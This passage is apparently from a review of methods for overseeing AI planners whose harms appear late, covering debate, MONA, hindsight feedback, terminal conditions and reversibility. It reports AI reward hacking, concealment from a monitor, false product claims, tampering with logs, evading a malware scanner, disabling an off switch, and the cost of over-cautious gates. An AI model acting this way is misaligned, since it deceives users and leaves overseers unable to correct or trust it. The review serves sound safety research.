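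In the migration example, the critic might say that next month's billing run will fail. The defender replies that billing will use the new database. The critic then points to the line in the billing program's settings that names the old database, and the overseer checks that line. The overseer has followed one path through a large tree of possible consequences, and because the critic chose where to go deeper, nobody needed to list billing programs as a trigger.

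This works if the critic can find the decisive point and the overseer can judge it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious difficulty, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose the case for a plan has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. The critic may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but if it has to pick a step at random, its chance of finding the flaw is one in a thousand. If it picks a sound step, the overseer may wrongly conclude that the criticism has failed.

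In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. The estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without finding the flaw. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the steps are independent and all necessary, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37 per cent.

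The guarantee requires an honest prover to find a stable argument for its claim, one in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. If the only case for a safe plan is a chain of a thousand steps, each of which must hold, the overseer may have to reject the plan even though every step is sound.

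## The case for changing the training signal

Longer reviews and debate help an overseer catch harm in the plans it receives, but they do not change the training that may have taught the planner to propose plans with late harms. In January 2025, two research groups proposed changing what that training rewards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) shortens the planner's horizon, so that training no longer rewards a step for what later steps earn. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) lengthens the judge's horizon by showing a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

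### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Let r_i be the reward at step i, T the last step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training then favours the action at step i with the highest expected value of

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

MONA keeps only the first term and adds an approval score, A_i:

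r_i + A_i

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A planner trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but it learns each step from the overseer's judgment that the step looked useful rather than from a later reward.

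In the coding experiment described earlier, the reward for the model's tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code it then writes to pass them. Suppose the overseer scores thorough tests at 1 and easy ones at 0.9, and the model's code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. (These scores are invented, but the weighting is the one used in the experiment.)

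| Tests the model writes | Weighted reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total, which ordinary training compares | First-step reward, which MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write easy tests because it credits them with the later success of the code. With MONA, the model learns to write thorough tests as long as the overseer scores easy ones slightly lower, even if the overseer doesn't know that easy tests are part of a trick.

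Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward counted in training. At step i, an ordinary agent has this incentive for every state and reward from then on, while a MONA agent has it only for the state, reward and approval at step i. A step whose only use is to push a harm past the overseer's review therefore has to earn approval on its own. The theorem does not rule out such a step, because the planner may still take it if it looks good for some other reason.

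### What the experiments found

In all three test settings, the researchers gave both methods the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding task, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. MONA produced lower measured rewards than ordinary training, but its code did better on the separate set of good tests. The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

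In the second setting, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predict it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored above this limit while almost never triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on each application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

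The team later cast doubt on the natural reading that the monitor taught the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. In one run they had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality. This changes the explanation for the hiding, but not the finding that MONA prevented it.

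The third setting is the grid world, in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and earn a reward for two. The researchers varied the planner's horizon from a single step to the whole task, and longer horizons made the hack more common. The more random noise they added to the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was some horizon at which it did well without hacking.

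Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at a major machine learning conference in 2025, but independent tests seem to be scarce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid-world result for agents built on neural networks. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent hacked 0 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath took these numbers from data that the original team had released and did not repeat the training at full scale. In the original experiment, two of three ordinary training runs learned to hack, so the 91.5 per cent may come from one of those runs rather than from an average of all three.

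Heath also tried replacing the ideal approval signal with one learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. One of the classifiers had learned to recognise the hack, so the experiment did not test MONA's main claim, that it works when the overseer cannot recognise the hack.

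### Approval is also a forecast

MONA removes foresight from the planner's training and relies on the overseer's foresight, which also has a horizon. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem for myopic training in 2020, and Filan (2025) put it to David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, in a podcast interview. The overseer judges a step by imagining what will follow and rating that imagined result. If the overseer mistakenly imagines a good result, MONA still rewards the step. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader imagines that the finished book will sell well, but doesn't realise that it would be propaganda for AI. The reader approves the paragraph, and the system learns to start books that way.

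Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step. MONA removes only the incentive to set up rewards at later steps. The horizon effect can therefore still occur within a single step. Suppose a planner can schedule a deletion for next month with one command. If the overseer doesn't think that far ahead, it may approve the command, and training will then reinforce it.

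They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because the planner has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and can't first lead it into unfamiliar situations. In the coding task, the model could still cheat in one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, but a small penalty for long code discouraged this.

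Dividing a task into smaller steps helps when the harm comes from how much a planner does between checks. It does not help much with the scheduled deletion, because that is a single short command however finely the overseer divides the task, and smaller steps do not limit how long its effects last.

Filan had a separate doubt about the coding task. If the overseer scores tests only on correctness, easy tests earn the same reward as thorough ones, so MONA wouldn't train the model to avoid easy ones. The tests it writes would then depend on how it behaved before training. Lindner replied that the language model scoring the tests probably favoured thorough ones a little, even though it was instructed to judge only validity and correctness. He expects human overseers to have a similar bias, because the preparations for a hack tend to look odd.

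This is plausible, but the team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the coding result does not show how much depends on the bias. A later grid-world experiment provides better evidence. The team started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. At least in that setting, MONA did not require an agent that already behaved well, though the approval signal favoured the intended behaviour.

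### Why the overseer should not watch the outcome

An overseer could try to improve its forecasts by observing what each step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring back multi-step hacking. In another version of the loan task, they had a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The planner learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model used that information without any further training.

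They describe a range of ways to construct approval, which become less safe as they depend more on outcomes:

- The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves steps that would help. This is among the safest options but rejects any plan that the overseer could not carry out.
- The overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the planner continues. The main experiments used this kind of approval.
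- The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve a trick that it had not understood.
- The overseer runs the rest of the task in a simulator or in the real world and rewards the step for the result. In the extreme case, this is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

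Extra information about the future helps only if the overseer understands why the outcome is good. A measured reward can't provide that understanding when the planner has learned to exploit the measurement.

### What MONA costs

A planner that learns only steps its overseer finds useful may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce the AlphaGo move that baffled top players.

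Two of their theorems show how much MONA's performance depends on the approval signal. If the approval equals the true value of continuing optimally, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of continuing as a human expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the second case, MONA can outperform the expert by choosing the best single step at each point, but it still relies on the expert's judgement for the rest of the plan.

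In January 2025, they judged that this sacrifice was not worthwhile for existing agents, which were too weak and worked on tasks where mistakes mattered too little. They recommended more monitoring for the time being, but expected it to become inadequate as agents grew more capable. In their example, an agent learns to make money by sending emails with malicious code, and a scanner catches the code. If developers then use ordinary training against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone.

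The argument works if the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in another. If it does both in the same step, and the scanner's verdict is part of that step's reward, the agent can still gain reward by evading the scanner.

### Showing the judge what happened

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different failure. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. People usually rate an answer before they know how its advice worked out, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can shape that expectation. Training may therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes, and MONA does not prevent this because it takes only one step.

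RLHS asks for the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to real harm, so a language model simulates them:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who may also be simulated.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a product.
3. A world model, which is another language model or a copy of the chatbot's own, simulates what happens next.
4. A judge sees the outcome and compares the service with that of another conversation.
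5. Training favours the conversation that the judge preferred.

The simulation may be inaccurate, but its prompt leaves out the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot can't make the simulated product look better by praising it.

In the main experiment, a shopper has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot has the full list of features, and the shopper has to ask about them. Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's actual benefit, called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have met the requirement scores 0.67.

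The table gives average results for chatbots built on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1, and the last column is the difference between the two scores.

| When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

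When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, but the average shopper would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it. A second training method gave a similar pattern, and the gap fell from 1.46 to 0.17.

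Those results rely on language models playing both the shoppers and the judges, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people. Immediately after deciding, people who used the ordinary chatbot and those who used the RLHS one were about equally satisfied, averaging 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65 for the ordinary chatbot but was 3.71 for the RLHS one. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the ordinary chatbot and 23 per cent for the RLHS one.

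This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice and that later ratings can correct the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about distant harms. Whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the chatbot answers, so the simulation only has to reveal a fact, not forecast a long series of events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated, multi-stage situations would need a more adaptive simulation.

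They also prove that a simulation of N steps can come close to unlimited hindsight. Let R be the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ the weight of each step relative to the one before. Stopping after N steps then misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1)·R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and N = 50, the bound is about 0.05 out of a possible 10 if γ is 0.9, and about 60 out of a possible 100 if γ is 0.99. A short simulation is therefore reliable when late effects count for little. An overseer with a limited review depth is worried about the opposite case, and the judge still misses a harm just past step N.

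Hindsight is also harder to protect when the AI system acts in the world instead of giving advice. A simulator can leave out what a chatbot says about a television, but it has to include an agent's actions because they cause the outcome. Training could then favour actions whose harms the simulator fails to predict. Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback for a related reason and treat their frozen-model experiment as an example of how it can fail. In the coding task, a judge shown only the outcome would see code that passed every test. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks, such as misleading advice, by other methods.

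### Penalising harm that comes to light later

A developer could also wait for real outcomes and penalise any harm that people discover. Christiano warned against this in November 2022, using the example of an AI system that writes software for a business. The company could judge the code without running it, or run it and measure how it performs and what users report in the first hour. Running it usually tells the company more, but rewarding the system based on those measurements also rewards anything that improves them, including altering logs and faking user reports.

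Some time later, the company may discover the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back. It labels those cases as examples of what not to do and trains the system on them. The tampering stops, but the system could have learned either of two rules:

- Do not tamper with the measurements.
- Do not tamper with the measurements in any way that people will catch later.

Both rules fit the new training data, because every penalised case is one that somebody caught. Under the second rule, the system now has a reason to take account of what happens long after the first hour, although the company only wanted help with a short task. If the company waits longer and penalises what it finds then, the same ambiguity returns at a longer horizon, much as the planner in the earlier delay example moved its harm past each deeper review. Christiano fears that developers who keep doing this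 will eventually be left with only the failures they can't correct.

Selection could produce this result without teaching any system a new rule. Christiano imagines that 5 per cent of AI systems have long-term goals and 95 per cent short-term ones. The short-term systems get caught because they take every chance to tamper, while the others wait. Suppose each round of late checks removes nine in ten of the short-term systems and none of the others. The share with long-term goals then rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. The checks would seem to be working very well because there would be far less tampering.

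In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that this requires people to ignore the problem. Even a superhuman system would find it hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage should surface and alarm people. The commenter also expected the businesses that used such systems to suffer much of the harm, as they do when they hire a dishonest employee, and so to have a reason to act. Another participant thought that society would suffer most of the harm, that companies would apply a familiar training method until the visible failures went away, and that regulators might even require them to use it.

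Christiano agreed that tampering would probably affect a company's profits, and that AI systems would not be very good at it until training made them better. But a company can make a common problem disappear by training against it, without fixing the cause. He thought developers would probably adopt a proper technical solution if a fairly easy one existed. Otherwise, competition would push them towards the quick fix, and the companies most willing to accept the risk would go ahead.

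The commenter is probably right that some failures would surface, but Christiano's argument depends on this, because those are the cases developers train against. The disagreement is about what people do next, and whether they can tell a system that has stopped tampering from one that has learned to avoid getting caught. Christiano thought well-organised developers could probably measure this by experiment. He put the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem under roughly current methods at 40 per cent, which he called a wild guess.

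### When late feedback is enough

Late feedback is much safer when no single mistake matters much. Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care mainly about its average behaviour over a period long enough for them to notice problems and retrain it. The overseer then doesn't need to forecast each harm, because it can repair the damage and correct the system before much more accumulates.

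Suppose an agent makes n harmful mistakes a day, each costing h, and developers take L days to discover the problem and retrain the agent. The total loss is n × h × L. An agent that sends 20 customers a day the wrong item, at a cost of $5 each, loses the company $3,000 over 30 days, which may be less than the cost of a long review of every order. But if one mistake could destroy the only copy of the company's records, a low average loss is not very reassuring, because retraining the agent would not restore them.

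Farquhar and colleagues give similar conditions for patching, their name for noticing bad behaviour and then changing the reward. The overseer has to recognise the behaviour as bad, and the developers have to find a correction that doesn't break the agent. They also have to be able to replace the old agent before it causes serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues considered this reasonable for the systems of January 2025, but not necessarily for later ones running critical processes.

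Christiano's earlier objection is relevant to the first of these conditions. If late penalties teach an agent to hide its mistakes, L has no limit, and even small losses can add up indefinitely. The harms must therefore be easy to discover as well as small and repairable. A wrong delivery is usually easy to discover because the customer complains, but the insecure code discussed earlier can go unnoticed for a year.

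Developers can try to keep an agent in a low-stakes setting by restricting what it can do, for instance by stopping it from permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a sensible precaution, but warn that in open-ended work there are usually many ways to get the same result. An agent that cannot delete a file might still overwrite it, or encrypt it and lose the key.

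## The case for approving only plans that end safely

An overseer could restrict the state in which the examined part of a plan ends, instead of restricting particular actions. Under such a terminal condition, it approves a plan only if someone could still keep things safe indefinitely from the last state it examines. The overseer has to know one safe way to continue from that state, but it doesn't have to forecast everything that happens afterward.

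The condition comes from model predictive control, a method for running chemical plants, robots and other machines. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the new state. Without a terminal condition, it can follow a series of plans that each look acceptable and reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists.

### A car and a wall

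Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 m away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and the overseer looks two seconds ahead. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 m/s it needs 40 m.

| Plan for the next two seconds | Speed at the end | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m |
| Drive on for half a second, then brake | 12.5 m/s | 15.6 m | 15.6 m |
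| Brake at once | 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m |

None of these plans includes a collision within two seconds, so an overseer that checked only for collisions would approve all three. But if the car drives on for two seconds, it will hit the wall at about 17 m/s even if it then brakes as hard as it can.

The terminal condition here is that the car must have enough distance left to stop. Driving on fails this condition, while braking at once meets it. Waiting half a second before braking also meets it, but leaves exactly the distance the car needs to stop.

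A slightly longer lookahead would not be an adequate substitute. With three seconds, the overseer would find that driving on ends in a collision. But it would still approve a plan to drive on for 0.9 seconds and then brake, which leaves the car 1 m from the wall and moving at 9.5 m/s when the three seconds end.

### Why a safe plan is always left

Let S be a set of states that the system never leaves if it starts there and follows some known policy. In the car example, S contains every state in which the car has enough room to stop, and the policy is to brake. Each metre of braking reduces both the distance left and the distance needed by one metre, so a car that starts braking in S stays in S.

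Now suppose the overseer approves a plan of N steps that ends in S.

1. The planner carries out the first step, and the remaining N − 1 steps still lead to S.
2. The known policy can add one step at the end without leaving S.
3. This gives a new plan of N steps that ends in S, which the overseer can approve.

The same argument applies after every step. The planner may propose something better than the new plan, but if it proposes nothing acceptable, a safe plan is still available. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the standard framework for terminal conditions to *Constrained model predictive control* by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000).

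*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) applies the condition to overseeing a planner that has no safety guarantee. Its predictive safety filter receives each action that a learning system proposes and searches for a backup plan that starts with that action and ends in a known safe set. If the filter finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that has one. If it cannot find any new plan, it continues with the one it found earlier.

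The filter only has to keep the system safe, which Wabersich and Zeilinger note is generally easier than controlling it well. This helps an overseer that is less capable than the planner, because it can approve a plan it doesn't fully understand as long as it understands how the system would reach a safe state.

### What the overseer has to know

The guarantee depends on S, which can be very hard to find. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes such sets as extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems. An engineer can instead choose a small set that is obviously safe, such as the states in which a machine is standing still, but the controller may then have to refuse many plans.

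In the car example, stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds, so a rule that every two-second plan must end at a standstill would reject all plans at that speed and limit the car to 10 m/s. With a four-second lookahead, the same rule would allow 20 m/s. A greater review depth can therefore partly compensate for an overseer's crude idea of safety. An overseer that knows exactly which states are safe needs almost no lookahead.

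The overseer's model also has to be right. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s every second, the car needs all 50 m to stop and has to brake immediately. At 3 m/s every second it needs 67 m, so no safe plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for errors like this by requiring a safety margin that grows with each step of the backup plan. A safe set can also become invalid when the surroundings change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose safe set depends on where the obstacles are, so a set computed for one room may be wrong in the next.

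### Checking software to a fixed depth

Software engineers have a similar problem when they try to prove that a program never enters a forbidden state. Bounded model checking searches for any sequence of up to k steps that leads to one. Any such sequence reveals a bug, but if the search finds none, the program could still fail at step k + 1.

A search to depth k proves the program safe if k reaches the completeness threshold, the depth beyond which searching can't find anything new. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022), this is the number of steps it takes to reach every state the program can reach. The threshold is often impractically large. A program with 30 bits of memory has more than a billion possible states, and the simplest upper limit on the threshold grows as fast as the number of states.

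The alternative is to find an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives an example in which a program starts with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2, and each step moves y's value to x, z's to y and x's to z. The values of x and y always differ, but this property isn't inductive, because the state (0, 1, 1) satisfies it and the next state, (1, 1, 0), doesn't. The stronger property that all three values differ is inductive, since moving them around cannot make two of them equal.

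The car example needs a stronger property for the same reason. "The car has not hit the wall" is true of a car 10 m from the wall and heading toward it at 20 m/s, even though that car can no longer stop in time. "The car has room to stop" rules out a collision now and stays true if the car brakes.

A software proof usually has to cover every step the program might take, whereas the overseer needs only one policy that stays in the safe set. But the overseer must be able to carry out that policy, so the proof no longer applies if the planner can disable the brakes.

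### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Impact measures penalise an AI agent for side effects, and researchers have used them to try to account for late harm without specifying a safe set. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the state after each action with a baseline state. In the stepwise version, this is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on that one step.

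A direct comparison of the two states misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact in both states. At the step when it breaks, the vase is already on the belt before the agent acts, so it breaks in the baseline too, and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

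Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen from each of the two states if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the simulation that starts after the action and survives in the other, so the penalty falls on the action that put the vase on the belt. They compare the simulations at every later step, because comparing them at only one would miss anything that happened afterward.

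Their formula gives later steps less weight, which brings back some of the horizon effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, breaking the vase after two steps would carry about 98 per cent of the full penalty. After 100 steps it would carry 37 per cent, and after 500 less than 1 per cent, so an agent that loses little by waiting would still benefit from delay.

The size of the penalty depends on how many states the agent can no longer reach, compared with the baseline. In three small grid worlds, this measure with the stepwise baseline avoided several faults that simpler penalties produce, such as the agent rescuing a vase for a reward and then putting it back on the belt. But none of these worlds rewarded the agent for an action with a delayed harm, so the results provide little evidence about how well rollouts prevent such harms.

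Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The car heading for the wall has the same problem, since driving on and doing nothing are the same action. A terminal condition avoids this by using a fallback that someone chose because it is safe.

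The fallback must also be one the overseer can use. In another test, the agent could disable its off switch, and some versions of the penalty failed to prevent this when the baseline was doing nothing for the whole task. Those versions penalised only the agent's loss of options, whereas disabling the switch takes options from the overseer.

### Safe states on a computer

Physics determines a car's stopping distance, but for an agent on a computer, somebody has to decide which states count as safe. One reasonable choice is any state from which an administrator can stop the agent, withdraw its access and restore a saved copy of the machine.

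If the overseer requires a full copy of the machine before the Python upgrade, it can approve the upgrade without knowing which services depend on the old version. If one of them fails, the administrator restores the copy. Requiring the copy in effect makes the decision low-stakes, to use Christiano's term. Approving only plans that end safely is also more permissive than requiring a quiet state, because a deletion may still be pending as long as someone can cancel it.

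Many agents lack the means to do this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can reverse its changes to the outside world only if the actions allow it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback their rarest capability and finds that even fewer can undo external effects. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent's context and environment to an earlier checkpoint while keeping a memory of what went wrong. But a checkpoint can't restore anything outside the environment it covers.

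Restoring a saved copy can itself do damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested several ways to recover a file that an agent had edited. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later changes. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but did not resolve overlapping changes. Unlike braking, then, a saved copy doesn't keep a state in the safe set indefinitely. A copy that made a change safely reversible on the day of approval may be of little use a month later on a busy machine.

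### Messages that nobody can take back

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for undoing an action exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Publishing data or sending a message to a customer fails the last requirement, even if the agent deletes the message a minute later.

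The two researchers sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the most harmless class, which is mainly for reading information, 115 were in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Specifying the safe set is evidently difficult even for a single tool call, and selection would favour plans that exploit any mistakes in it.

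The classification may still help an overseer decide when to ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and their rules would have required approval for that action in all 29. A simpler rule that required approval before any change would have done so in 18. Their rules covered the other 11 only because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule.

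### The cost of refusing

A strict terminal condition would stop an agent from sending any email, since nobody can unsend one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how a rule of this kind affects an agent's work. Before each tool call that would change something, the system uses a hand-written description of each tool to look for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It scores the sequence by its least reversible step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8.

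They tested six models on simulated customer service. The table gives the average task reward for four of them.

| Agent's model | Airline, no gate | Airline, with POLAR | Retail, no gate | Retail, with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

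Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, the gate raised the average reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped weaker agents with airline bookings, perhaps because it blocked many of their mistakes. Stronger agents usually did worse with it, probably because more of the calls it blocked were correct. The reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so these results show the drawbacks of caution much better than its benefits.

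Some over-caution is unavoidable if an overseer cannot tell safe situations from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups situations and actions that look similar to a robot's safety filter. Suppose 20 of 100 safe actions fall into groups that also contain an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per group and approves nothing unsafe must refuse at least those 20. In the paper's navigation task, the filter that best separated safe from unsafe cases also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

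An overseer can refuse fewer actions if it accepts a small risk of approving an unsafe one. Mootz and colleagues use past unsafe actions to set the filter's threshold so that the probability of approving a new unsafe action stays below a chosen limit, such as 1 per cent. A 1 per cent limit requires at least 99 past examples, and the method works only if new unsafe actions are statistically similar to the old ones. Training a planner on the filter's decisions could break that assumption.

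### Recovery by AI agents

The overseer could approve more plans if an agent could reliably repair harm afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has already caused harm on a computer and has to repair it within 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel instead of a private one.

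The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two versions that drafted ten recovery plans and chose one. In the first version, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans made the choice. In the second, a general language model chose using a written list of what people value in a recovery. Human judges preferred the first version to plain Sonnet 4.5 about 67 per cent of the time, a lead of 120 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. They preferred the second to plain Sonnet 4.5 about 61 per cent of the time, a lead of 75 points.

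These are relative preferences, so they don't show how often an agent fully repaired the harm. In the spreadsheet case, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access and posts the file in the right channel. Those steps are sensible, but a colleague who has seen a salary may still remember it. People also disagreed about what a good recovery is, and when two of them compared the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). An overseer that relies on recovery therefore also has to decide whose idea of an acceptable outcome defines the safe set.

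Li and colleagues assume that something has already detected the harm, which is a large assumption for harms that appear late. Unlike a driver who can see the wall, the owner of a compromised computer may not know there is anything to recover from. They warn that developers who expect to be able to repair harm may put less effort into preventing it.

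## What decides between these views

Longer reviews, a changed training signal and terminal conditions all depend on assumptions about what an overseer can do. Researchers have tested a few of these assumptions and could test most of the others. The four most important concern how far ahead forecasts stay reliable, whether an overseer can recognise an unsettled plan, what resources review requires, and how planners change when they are trained or selected using the overseer's verdicts.

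### Whether forecasts hold at depth

Looking further along a plan helps only if the overseer's forecasts are still accurate at the extra depth. If they are, the case for longer reviews is strong. If they become unreliable after a few steps, a terminal condition looks better, because it requires the overseer to predict only how the fallback would go. Poor foresight would also weaken MONA, whose overseer judges each step by predicting what will follow.

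Zhao and colleagues measured this by testing seven language models as predictors on recorded runs from two benchmarks. Liu, Yang and colleagues designed the first, HarnessAudit (*Auditing Agent Harness Safety*), to check an agent's whole run for faults such as opening files without permission or passing information to the wrong agent. The second, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks.

The predictor received the run so far and the agent's proposed next action. It judged whether the action at a given horizon would be risky, and which safety rules it would break. Horizon 1 was the proposed action, so horizon 6 was five actions later. Zhao and colleagues tested horizons 1 to 6 on HarnessAudit and 1 to 3 on IS-Bench. They also varied how much the predictor knew about the rules, and whether it predicted the outcome at the horizon directly or forecast each step on the way.

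For several models, risk recall (the share of risky actions that the predictor flagged) dropped sharply after horizon 1, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. The predictors also got worse at naming a rule that the agent would break. Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later HarnessAudit horizon than at the first, regardless of the rules it received or how it forecast. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it jumped to the horizon, and some of the household results recovered at later steps.

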